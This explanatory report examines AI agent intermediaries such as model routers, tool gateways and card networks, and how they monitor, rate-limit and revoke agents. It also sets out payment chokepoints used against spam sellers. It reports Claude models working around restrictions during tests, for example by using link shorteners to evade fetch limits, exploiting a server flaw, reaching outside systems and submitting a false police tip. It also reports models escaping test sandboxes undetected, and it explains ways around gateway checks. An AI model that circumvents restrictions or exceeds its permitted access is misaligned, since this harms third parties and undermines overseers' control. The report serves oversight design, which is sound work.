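# Central intermediaries for AI agents: oversight and the risk of shared failure

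## What is an agent intermediary, and what passes through it?

An agent intermediary is any service or software that AI agents' requests, actions or payments pass through on the way to their target. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) does not count a program as an agent if it lacks this loop and only sends a language model a prompt and uses the answer.

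Few companies want to connect each of their agents directly to everything it needs, because every AI provider issues its own keys and bills, every supplier's system has its own login, and the finance and security departments want one record of what the agents did. Companies therefore route the agents' connections through a shared point. This point is a chokepoint if many actions must pass through it, because whoever controls it can observe or stop them. Often it is also a single point of failure, which means that everything that depends on it stops when it fails.

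An intermediary can sit between an AI agent and the systems it acts on because the agent acts only by sending messages. A language model produces only text, so to get something done it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and fills in its arguments, such as "reserve part 4471, quantity 1". Separate software carries out the call and returns the result to the model. Whoever relays the message can log, hold, change or drop it.

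Two open standards have made these messages more uniform. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, sets out how an AI application asks a server which tools it offers and then calls them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a flight booking, in which the airline's server offers separate tools for searching, choosing a seat, reserving it and paying. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, sets out how agents from different makers describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. Neither standard is an intermediary, because a message format doesn't carry traffic. But once many tools accept the same format, a company can put a single checkpoint in front of all of them.

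### One order and four intermediaries

Suppose a seal fails in a pump at a bottling plant, and the plant's agents have to find and buy a $480 replacement. The order passes through an orchestrator, a model router, a tool gateway and a card network.

An orchestrator is a program or agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. In this example, it receives the instruction to get the pump running by Thursday, then assigns one agent to identify the seal and another to buy it. It has access to the purpose of the whole job and whatever the worker agents report back, but not necessarily to each step they take. It holds the company's internal credentials and should give each worker only those it needs. It can refuse or postpone the purchase, and because it writes the workers' instructions, it can also change the order more thoroughly than anything later in the chain. If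 it asks for ten seals, later checks will find a well-formed order for ten seals. If it fails, this job stops, perhaps with a seal reserved but not paid for, without affecting other companies.

The plant is ahead of common practice on this point. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists an orchestrator with specialised delegates among the standard arrangements. But when the Gradient Institute, the Australian research body that produced that report, consulted companies for its 2026 report, it found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another (Reid and colleagues, 2026). Coding assistants were the exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a programming task in parallel. The consultations covered a selection of firms, mostly in marketplaces, insurance, finance and agent start-ups, so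 they give an impression of the market but can't establish how common connected agents are.

The purchasing agent now needs a model to decide what to do, and it reaches one through a model router. A gateway is an intermediary that checks, logs and forwards agents' calls to models or tools; a model router is a gateway that offers many AI models behind one address and holds the keys to their providers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe the sequence. The agent sends its request under a key that the router issued. The router checks that key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches the provider's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and records how much text went each way. (Some engineers also use "routing" for choosing which model suits a question, which is a separate job.)

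To do this, the router has to end the agent's encrypted connection and open a second one to the provider. The router can then read everything that passes through it, including the description of the broken pump, the supplier's quote, the delivery address, the tool calls, and any password in the conversation. The operator can refuse requests or slow them down by limiting how many an account may send. The operator can also rewrite the answer, and as Xie and colleagues point out, the agent cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute. A changed part number would look like the model's own choice. If the router goes down, agents with no other route to a model cannot plan their next step, even if the supplier, the bank and the models are all working. Routers protect customers against the failure of any one provider, but make them depend more on the router. OpenRouter,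 the best-known hosted router, advertises that it falls back to other providers when one goes down.

An agent sends requests through the router many times in a single job. Many model interfaces keep no memory between calls, so the agent resends the conversation each round. If the purchasing agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions (a token is a fragment of text, somewhat shorter than an English word on average) and adds 1,000 per round, the router receives 5,000 tokens in the first round, 6,000 in the second and 14,000 in the tenth. Over ten rounds, buying one seal sends a total of 95,000 tokens through the router.

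When the model's answer contains a tool call, the call goes to the tool gateway, which stands between the agents and the systems they act on: the plant's stock database, the supplier's ordering service and the mail server. The gateway has the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the calling agent's identity, but it usually lacks the conversation that led to the call. It stores the logins for those systems, so the agents don't need them. It can refuse a call, hold it until a person approves, or rewrite it, for instance by removing a field that contains personal data. Errico and colleagues propose such a gateway as the single place where a company enforces its rules on agents. InfoQ's *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI's Pace of Change* puts model routing, agent identity, rules on actions and the audit record into one control layer, which would merge this stop with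 the previous one.

If the tool gateway breaks down, the agents can still plan but cannot act. If only its checking component breaks down, a gateway designed to fail closed blocks the order, while one designed to fail open lets it through unchecked.

All this applies only to calls that reach the gateway. Coverage is the share of agents' relevant actions that pass through the intermediary. MCP can connect over a network, but it also has a local mode, in which the application starts the tool server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly, so a gateway on the company network never receives them. Employees can install such servers without an engineer's help, as Errico and colleagues note, so a security department may not know which ones exist.

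The last stop is a payment intermediary, a service that moves money on an agent's or its owner's instruction. The supplier's payment processor sends the charge to a card network, which forwards it to the bank that issued the plant's card and returns the bank's decision. The network has the card number or a substitute for it, the merchant, the amount and the time, but no information about the pump. If a substitute is used, the network or its partner keeps the table that links it to the card number. The bank normally decides whether to approve the payment, though the network can also block a card or a merchant. The network can delay a payment too, but if it changed the amount, the supplier and the plant would soon notice when they compared their books. If the network failed, people and agents with no other way to pay would be unable to buy anything through it. The plant could still buy its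 seal on invoice if it has an account with the supplier.

The orchestrator has the most information about why the plant is buying a seal, and its failure affects one job. The card network receives almost no information about the purpose of a purchase, but its failure could affect millions of merchants. A hosted model router receives the full text of each request and also serves a very large number of customers, which is why so much of the argument about agent intermediaries concerns routers.

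If the plant had no regular supplier, it might use two more kinds of intermediary. A broker finds a counterpart for a request, such as a seller with the right seal in stock, and passes messages between the two sides. It can favour one seller over another without refusing anyone. An agent registry is a directory of agents or tools that records who runs each one and where to reach it. If the registry fails, it can't introduce new agents, but agents that already have an address can carry on. A listing may also offer less assurance than buyers assume. To enter a server in the MCP registry in 2025, a developer had to prove ownership of a code repository or a web domain, but Errico and colleagues stress that nobody reviewed the code or scanned it for malware.

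### Three kinds of concentration

The plant may run its own gateway. All its agents then depend on one component, but no one outside the plant does, and the people affected by an outage are colleagues of the people who can repair it. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for settings where one organisation controls every agent in a system, and a private gateway fits that setting well.

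Or the plant may rent a hosted gateway that serves many firms. When OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August 2026, it reported having more than 10 million developers and companies as users and a staff of 90. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) gives the price as more than $7 billion. In the spare-part example, if the supplier used Stripe, the deal would put the model router and the supplier's payment processor under one owner. OpenRouter promised that no parent company would influence its routing, but customers have little means of checking this.

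Moving from private gateways to a shared hosted one can make companies' outages simultaneous without changing their average downtime. Suppose that 100 companies each run a gateway that is down one day in a hundred, at unrelated times. On an average day, one company's agents are down. If all 100 companies move to a single hosted gateway with the same record, that average stays the same, but one day in a hundred all their agents go down together, and neither their competitors nor their suppliers can fill in for them.

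Gateways that look independent can also rely on the same software, infrastructure or models. Two companies with separate gateways, staff and keys may run the same open-source package, rent space in the same cloud region, or send most of their requests to the same model. If something they share fails, both gateways can fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Xie and colleagues cite tens of thousands of installations for the most widely deployed open-source router template, and a flaw in such a template affects each copy until its operator installs a fix. The same concern applies to LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that attackers have already breached. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models go wrong on the same inputs.

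This last kind is the hardest to notice, because it does not appear in a company's list of suppliers. The bottling plant might keep a second gateway in reserve without knowing that both run in the same data centre. The kinds can also overlap. For example, a private gateway built from a common package may forward every request to a hosted router.

### How much traffic the intermediaries carry

The best public data are token counts. OpenRouter publishes its volume, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026) reports the figure for late November. For providers' own interfaces, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's rate per minute, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) gives a daily average for OpenAI from a year earlier. Converted to weekly totals, the figures compare as follows.

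| Service | Period | Tokens per week | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | November 2025 | 7 trillion | Yicai Global |
| OpenRouter | August 2026 | over 70 trillion | OpenRouter |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 210 trillion | Yicai Global |
| OpenAI's developer interface | October 2025 | about 60 trillion | Aubakirova and Midha |
| Google's developer interfaces | third quarter of 2025 | about 71 trillion | Rijo |
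| Google's developer interfaces | third quarter of 2026 | about 320 trillion | Rijo |

In a year, OpenRouter's volume rose from about a tenth of Google's to about two thirds. That is a striking change for a company of 90 people, but the ratio is not a market share. The periods compared differ by some weeks, and the counts may overlap, since a request that reaches a Google model through OpenRouter can appear in both. As Yicai Global points out, OpenRouter's figure also excludes requests that customers send directly to providers, through cloud platforms, or to models on their own machines.

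Tokens are also a poor measure of how much depends on a service. Between early January and mid-November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Much of the growth came from cheap models. A single version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash accounted for 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the November week, nearly a third, so customers relied heavily on one model even though the router offers hundreds. The counts also don't separate agents from chat programs or bulk text processing. If every token belonged to a job like the plant's, at 95,000 tokens each, 210 trillion tokens would represent about 2.2 billion jobs a week, but only 22 million if the typical job were a long programming session that used a hundred times as many tokens.

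The numbers are even weaker for tool gateways and for routers that companies run themselves. Errico and colleagues mention more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote, a small program that links AI applications to remote tool servers. Downloads are a poor measure of deployment, because an automated build system may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day for one team, while a single downloaded copy may serve a whole company for a year. They also cite a search by the security firm Knostic that found over 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. The search shows that the servers were reachable, but not whether any agent used them. User counts can be unclear too. OpenRouter's home page lists more than 10 million global users in one place and, beside a count of applications, more than 4.2 million in another.

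Nobody has published a measurement of the share of all agent actions across the economy that pass through an intermediary. There is also no public count of how many gateways depend on the same package, cloud or model, and estimating how far a common-cause failure could spread would require that count.

The question behind these missing numbers is how much oversight a gateway gives, and whether that oversight is worth the risk of a failure that reaches everyone who depends on it. If one of the plant's agents starts ordering parts that nobody asked for, an engineer can cancel that agent's key at the gateway. This cuts the agent off from every system behind the gateway, because it never had the supplier's login or the provider's key. For the same reason, when the gateway fails, the agents that were working properly lose access too. If the gateway is hosted, a failure can cut off the agents of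 thousands of companies at once.

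## How does an intermediary monitor, limit and stop agents?

An intermediary controls agents by running the same few checks on every call before forwarding it, and by keeping a searchable record. In the bottling plant, the purchasing agent has found a supplier with the seal in stock and asks the tool gateway to reserve one. The gateway must check which agent is asking, whether that agent is allowed to make the reservation, and whether the request's contents look right.

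### One call through the gateway

The gateway identifies the agent by a credential sent with the call, such as a secret key or a signed pass with an expiry time. If all the plant's agents share one key, the log shows only that "the plant" reserved a seal, and an engineer who cancels the key stops every agent. If each agent instance (one running copy, with its own task and history) has its own credential, she can stop the purchasing agent and leave the stock-keeping agent running. An orchestrator should therefore obtain a new credential for each worker it starts, with a record of which agent requested it. But the gateway checks only the credential, so anyone who steals a valid one passes this check.

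The gateway checks the call against a set of rules before authorising it. For example, the purchasing agent may order from four suppliers for up to $1,000 at a time, while larger orders wait for a manager. Engineers usually have the gateway refuse any call that no rule permits, because a list of forbidden actions is likely to leave something out. Rules that check each call separately are easy to get around, even by accident. An agent could place ten separate orders for a $480 seal, each under the $1,000 limit, and spend $4,800 in total. To catch this, the gateway has to keep a running total for each agent or job.

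A permitted call can still have the wrong contents, such as a quantity of 400 or a customer's bank details in the order notes. Simple inspection looks for patterns, like a string of digits that could be a card number. More elaborate inspection uses a second AI model to judge whether the call fits the task. Either kind can prevent harm only if it finishes before the call runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a check that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built after several of its models reached real computer systems during security tests. The check uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to look for attempts to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Gateways can also inspect results for prompt injection, which is text that an attacker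 has written to pass as instructions to the agent and may have placed in a web page or a supplier's email.

The gateway then logs the time of the call, the agent's credential, the job, the tool, the arguments, the rule that applied and the result. It should also log refused calls, since a run of them is often an early sign of trouble. Agents must not be able to edit the log. A common safeguard is a store that accepts only additions, where each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a missing entry causes a mismatch.

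A rate limit caps how many calls an agent can make in a given time. Many gateways use a method called the token bucket, in which a token is a permit to make one call and has nothing to do with fragments of text. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* per second until it is full. Each call uses up one token, and the gateway delays or refuses any call that arrives when the bucket is empty. In *t* seconds an agent can spend at most the *b* tokens in a full bucket plus the *rt* tokens that arrive in the meantime:

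calls in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

With *b* = 20 and *r* = 5 per second, at most 20 + 5 × 60 = 320 calls pass in a minute. An agent can make up to 25 calls in one second, which allows short bursts of work, but over an hour the refill rate accounts for 18,000 of the 18,020 possible calls.

Those settings might suit an agent that looks up stock levels, but they would be far too generous for one that spends money. If the purchasing agent went wrong and an engineer took ten minutes to notice, it could place 3,020 orders. With a bucket of three tokens that gains one an hour, it could place only three in that time, for $1,440 worth of seals. The limit doesn't screen out mistaken orders, but it gives people time to notice them before the agent places many more.

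Limits on individual agents don't control what many agents do together. Suppose 1,000 agents from many companies may each make 5 calls a minute to a supplier, and a rumour of a seal shortage leads each of them to make 3. Every agent is within its limit, but the supplier's service receives 3,000 calls a minute and fails if it can handle only 2,000. A company running one of these agents sees only three harmless calls. The operator of a hub that carries all 1,000 agents' traffic can see the total and put a second bucket in front of the supplier that refills at 2,000 a minute, or two calls per agent. The supplier can also count its own traffic, but if the agents spread their calls over 30 suppliers, each supplier receives an unremarkable 100 a minute, and only the hub's operator can tell that 1,000 agents have started doing the same thing.

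An engineer stops an agent by revoking (cancelling) its credential, and how quickly this works depends on the design. If the gateway checks a central list of valid credentials on every call, revocation takes effect immediately, but no agent can work when the list is unavailable. If the gateway can verify a signed pass by itself, agents can keep working during an outage of the list, but a revoked agent can also keep working until its pass expires. With a 15-minute pass and the 20-token bucket, it could make up to 20 + 5 × 900 = 4,520 more calls. Revocation doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, or stop any workers it started, because they have their own credentials. The engineer has to revoke those as well, and can find them only if the system recorded which agent requested each one.

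To trace an incident, an engineer follows the records backwards. If the supplier complains weeks later about ten reserved seals that nobody paid for, she uses the reservation number to find the call in the tool gateway's log, then uses the credential to identify the job and the person who wanted the pump repaired. The log shows an order for ten, the model router may have the conversation in which the model produced that number, and the orchestrator has the instruction it gave the purchasing agent. She can join these three records only if they all carry the same job number. If the orchestrator's instruction was to order ten, revoking the purchasing agent would not have fixed the problem.

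### Three conditions from 1972

James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set out what such a checkpoint needs. It dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances, and described a reference monitor, a component that allows or blocks every attempt by a program to reach data. The study required that every attempt go through the monitor, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

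A checkpoint has full coverage only if it is always invoked, and a single wrong setting can break that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests built by one partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. The environment's settings were almost the only defence, so no detector misclassified the connections as they went out.

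A check can also run every time and still examine the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A short link hides the address it leads to, so a gateway that compares only the short link with its list of permitted sites can approve a destination it never checked.

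A gateway is harder to protect from tampering by agents than by most other programs, because companies often use agents to write and install software. A coding agent may have enough access to change the gateway's settings or restart it. The rules, keys and logs therefore belong on machines and accounts that the agents cannot reach. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards to keep the model's API keys outside the environment where the agent runs.

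Modern gateways are furthest from meeting the size condition. Checking a credential, looking up a rule and counting calls take little code, which a team could test thoroughly. But a language model that inspects calls has billions of parameters, and nobody can analyse it completely. One way to limit the risk is to keep the fixed rules in a small core and let the model do nothing except refuse calls that the rules would allow. An attacker who fools the model can then get a bad call through only if the rules permit it. Commercial gateways tend to get larger, because customers also want them to provide billing, caching and a choice of models, and each addition is more code that could contain a flaw.

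### Checks between strangers

A company's gateway can monitor, limit and stop only that company's agents. The supplier that receives the plant's order can't see the plant's logs or revoke its credentials. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for dealings between separate parties like these. It compares them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing how people learn to drive.

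One proposal is an agent ID, an identifier for a single agent instance that can also carry information such as certificates about its tools or the level of human supervision. Unlike a login, which works at one service, the ID would stay with the agent across services and link worker agents to the agent that started them. Investigators could then reconstruct a harmful job that an agent had split into harmless-looking pieces. The ID could also lead to a responsible person or company without making the name public, if a trusted intermediary held the name and released it only when there was cause. Chan and colleagues concede that leaked activity records would help attackers choose which agents to target, that IDs can be stolen, and that an ID is of little use until other parties recognise it.

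Agent channels would give agents a separate entrance to a service. If malicious text began copying itself from agent to agent, the supplier could close that entrance and keep its website open to human customers. Higher rate limits might draw agents to the separate entrance, but it's hard to keep them out of the ordinary one. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that there might be little time to encourage the use of agent channels, because agents could soon learn to use interfaces made for people. By July 2026, a Claude model was filling in forms on public websites.

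The paper also proposes letting the people, companies and agents who deal with an agent file incident reports about it. The supplier could report that an unknown agent had tried to reserve the same part forty times. According to Chan and colleagues, these reports would matter most for agents that run on their owners' machines, where no intermediary can monitor them. Somebody would have to filter out false reports, which agents can now write convincingly and in bulk.

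Rollbacks would void or reverse an agent's action, for example by cancelling a reservation or returning a payment. They would reduce the damage from problems that monitoring missed, except where the action can't be undone, as when an agent operating a robot injures someone. Easy reversal could also make developers and users less careful, since others would bear the consequences of their mistakes, and merchants could find it hard to predict demand if orders were often cancelled. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance by charging premiums or deductibles for access to rollbacks.

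The paper is a research agenda rather than a report of trials, but it surveys what already existed in 2025. The table includes oversight layers, the paper's term for a monitor combined with a way for a person or a trusted program to step in.

| Proposal | In use or built by 2025 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Keys and access passes for single services | Recognition across services and between agents |
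| Agent channels | Early protocols and browsers made for agents | A reliable way to separate agents from other traffic |
| Oversight layers | Approval steps in some agent software | Alerts that people keep paying attention to |
| Incident reports | Company bug bounties and public databases, with reports from people | Reports from agents, and a commitment by industry or government to respond |
| Rollbacks | Bank reversals, content removal and a research system that restores a saved state | Similar tools in other fields, and capacity for many more requests |

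Since then, organisations have mostly built the parts that one operator can install alone. Examples include Anthropic's classifier and new controls at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest security tests after agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months later, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Chan and colleagues had expected this pattern, because an oversight layer helps its owner even if nobody else has one, while an ID needs wide adoption.

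*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls for a larger system, a market in which many limited agents trade skills with one another. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, worry that these agents could together reach abilities that none of them has alone. They would keep the market apart from the open internet and from real financial systems. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and people would verify payments, messages and code before these took effect. Safety measures in each agent, monitoring, and regulation would form three further layers around the market's rules. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to trace responsibility among so many agents and that "centralised oversight may not be possible".

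The case for layers depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If the monitors run on the same AI model and have the same blind spots, close to 10% may get past both.

The market's rules are also meant to prevent runaway dynamics, for example with a tiered circuit breaker. Stock exchanges in the United States pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A hub could do something similar with agents. If the supplier normally receives 3,000 calls a minute, the hub could halve each agent's limit at 6,000, hold all purchases for human approval at 12,000 and shut the agent channel at 30,000. Tiers give the operator options between doing nothing and cutting everyone off, and a false alarm at the lowest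 tier only slows the agents down. The exchanges' breakers have been used in practice, halting trading four times in March 2020. For markets of AI agents the idea is still a proposal, and operators have little past data for choosing thresholds like those above.

### What a gateway misses

Besides using local tool servers, an agent on an employee's laptop can edit files and run programs without calling the gateway. Better detection does little to close this gap in coverage. If 60% of harmful actions pass through the gateway and its detector catches 90% of those, it catches 54% of the total. A detector that catches 99% would raise this to only about 59%, whereas raising coverage to 90% with the old detector would raise it to 81%. The share caught may be lower in practice, because people who find the gateway's rules inconvenient have the most reason to go around it.

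A call to the tool gateway contains the action but not the intention behind it, so it doesn't show whether an order for ten seals is a sensible reserve, a mistake or the start of a fraud. Monitors do better if they also receive the model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, notes that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

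The evidence on monitors that receive only an agent's actions has become less reassuring. In AISI's tests, recent models more often escaped from weakly protected simulated environments without triggering an alarm than earlier models did, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The researchers had asked the models to try, so the result shows ability, not how often an agent would attempt this at work. The tests also didn't involve commercial gateways. But the result fits the broader conclusion of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

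### Ninety true alerts and ten thousand false ones

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose that 10 million calls pass through a gateway in a day and 100 of them are harmful. If the detector catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts would take about 840 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 105 people.

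The company could skip the review and have the gateway block every flagged call, but then each false alarm would block legitimate work. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless call in a thousand, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls in a job has a 9.5% chance of having at least one blocked. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about nine harmless calls in a million, less than a hundredth of that rate.

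A second check on the flagged calls takes fewer resources. If it clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, people have to review about 100 false alerts and 81 true ones, which is manageable. However, it also dismisses nine harmful calls, on top of the ten that the detector missed. These figures assume that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first. They also treat every call separately, which is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent that has gone wrong often makes several harmful calls, so a monitor that reviews whole jobs has more than one chance to detect the problem.

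Anthropic's search for the security incidents shows the same problem on a larger scale. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first stage was deliberately broad, so its flags weren't errors in the usual sense, but no human team could have read them all. An earlier, narrower scan had missed a set of transcripts, so an incident from January 2026 was discovered only in August.

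Human review can also fail. Chan and colleagues expect reviewers to start ignoring alerts that come too often or are hard to understand. Something similar happened in Anthropic's training work, where automated monitors flagged faulty exercises but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer.

### Quick to stop, slow to notice

Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026 is a practical test of central control, since one company ran both the agents and most of the checks on them. Besides the link-shortening, Anthropic reported that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data behind an access token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the cases as "persistence",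 in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It ran the tests and also controlled their connection to the internet, so it didn't have to negotiate with other companies or track down individual agents. A chokepoint gives its owner this advantage when the owner wants to stop something. The decision covered only Anthropic's own evaluations, not agents run by customers.

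Noticing the problem took much longer. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders, and the model filled in its tip form as if it might have information about a case. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Mae Anderson, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them, and then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. CBS News (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

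Anthropic's monitoring of its evaluations makes the delay less surprising. The company wrote in August that it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews one transcript in twenty, a single false tip has a 95% chance of escaping review. A check on every outgoing action would have covered the form, but could have blocked it only if it detected a problem. The form was open to the public, the fields were filled in properly, and the falsehood was apparent only to someone who knew that a model had made up the task. A filter at the receiving end kept the tip from reaching the police.

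The disclosure supports the claim that central control makes agents easy to stop. It is much weaker evidence that central control makes their mistakes easy to notice, because noticing them depends on how much of the record anyone reads.

### When only the gateway holds the keys

Supporters of central routing rightly point out that a company can address the worry about coverage by making the gateway the only route that works. If the supplier accepts orders only from the plant's account, and only the gateway has the login, an agent that bypasses the gateway can't get past the login page, so the company doesn't have to find every agent on every laptop. The gateway then covers nearly all use of the supplier's ordering service, provided that no employee has a separate account and no old password is still stored in a file.

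This works for actions that need a credential, but the Philadelphia form needed none. To limit what agents do on open websites, the company also has to control the network. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so outside connections need explicit permission. With both measures, an agent can log in or connect only by an approved route. It can still act on its own machine, for example by deleting files, and do whatever the approved route allows.

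Restricting agents to a gateway and a short list of permitted sites hinders ordinary work. A research agent that needs the open web is of little use with such a list, and someone has to decide on every addition. The company also depends more on the gateway, because an outage leaves the agents no other route and an attacker who breaks in could take every stored login at once.

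## Did chokepoints help oversight in payments and the domain name system?

The payments chokepoint gave brand owners and card networks power over illegal online sellers, but blocking those sellers' domain names achieved much less. The best evidence comes from the years around 2010, when spam email advertised counterfeit pills, watches and software in enormous volumes. A seller could replace a lost domain name within minutes, but one who lost the account for receiving card payments might need weeks to find a new bank, and some gave up.

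### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of a spammer's business that was hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from outside partners and others from spam-sending malware that the team ran under controlled conditions. Their software visited the advertised sites, grouped those that looked alike and matched them to affiliate programmes. These businesses run the shops and pay spammers a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale. The team then placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks received the money.

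A single order could involve half a dozen countries. One spam message led to a shop called Pharmacy Express, whose domain name came from a Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names). The server that translated the name into a network address was in China, the website in Brazil and the payment page in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

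Some of these services were concentrated but still easy to replace. A single registrar, NauNet, had supplied almost 40% of the domains, but there were roughly 900 other accredited registrars, and a name could cost less than a dollar in bulk. Access to a thousand hacked computers in Asia, which could relay a website's traffic, cost $5 to $10. Payment services were harder to replace. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. A business needs a merchant account to take card payments, and the researchers could not find even a middleman who would open one in under five days.

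The 95% figure is weighted by spam volume, not sales, so it gives too much weight to programmes that advertised heavily but sold little. The researchers also assumed that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which their test orders supported with two exceptions. They kept ordering for another four months. Many programmes switched banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already identified.

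In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the banks on such a list. They could only predict at the time that, with a modest number of undercover purchases to keep it current, the list would change faster than sellers could find new banks.

### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners and card networks soon tested it. A brand owner could buy a fake copy of its product and send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and demand that it act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders with Visa cards, 429 of which went through, and obtained records of about 170 complaints against the programmes' merchant accounts.

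Nearly all accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The researchers checked where the programme's next successful order went, and compared this with what happened after accounts fell out of use without a known complaint.

| Next order from the same programme | No known complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
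| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly led sellers to switch banks. Only software sellers were more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint. Six of their 16 accounts with a complaint had no successor, compared with 8 of the 44 without one. Among drug sellers, the share with no successor was lower after a complaint, at 4 of 32 compared with 26 of 141. These numbers are small, and banks may have closed some of the accounts without complaints under other kinds of pressure, which would distort the comparison. Some sellers had also learned to recognise undercover buyers, so a refused order doesn't prove that a seller had lost its bank.

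For software, the sellers' own messages are better evidence. From November 2011, one large software maker complained about all the counterfeit programmes and pursued each new account the programmes opened. A programme called OEMPay told its advertisers to stop sending customers while it looked for a bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programmes had closed. In fact, two stayed open by dropping the complaining company's products and selling other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its goods. Drug sellers faced a patchier campaign, and their business was larger and more profitable.

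Even a seller who found another bank could lose a lot of money. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller with $1 million in monthly sales and a 180-day hold would have about $600,000 at risk whenever an account closed.

The surviving programmes changed how they sold. Some demanded photo identification to keep out investigators, and an advertiser for one of these reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Others offered generic drugs in place of brand names. Many disguised their payments: in 2010 close to 90% of drug payments carried the correct code for the type of business, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Enforcement had thus made the card networks' data less reliable,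 although sellers who lied risked heavy fines and sudden closure. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin apparently failed because most customers wanted to pay by card.

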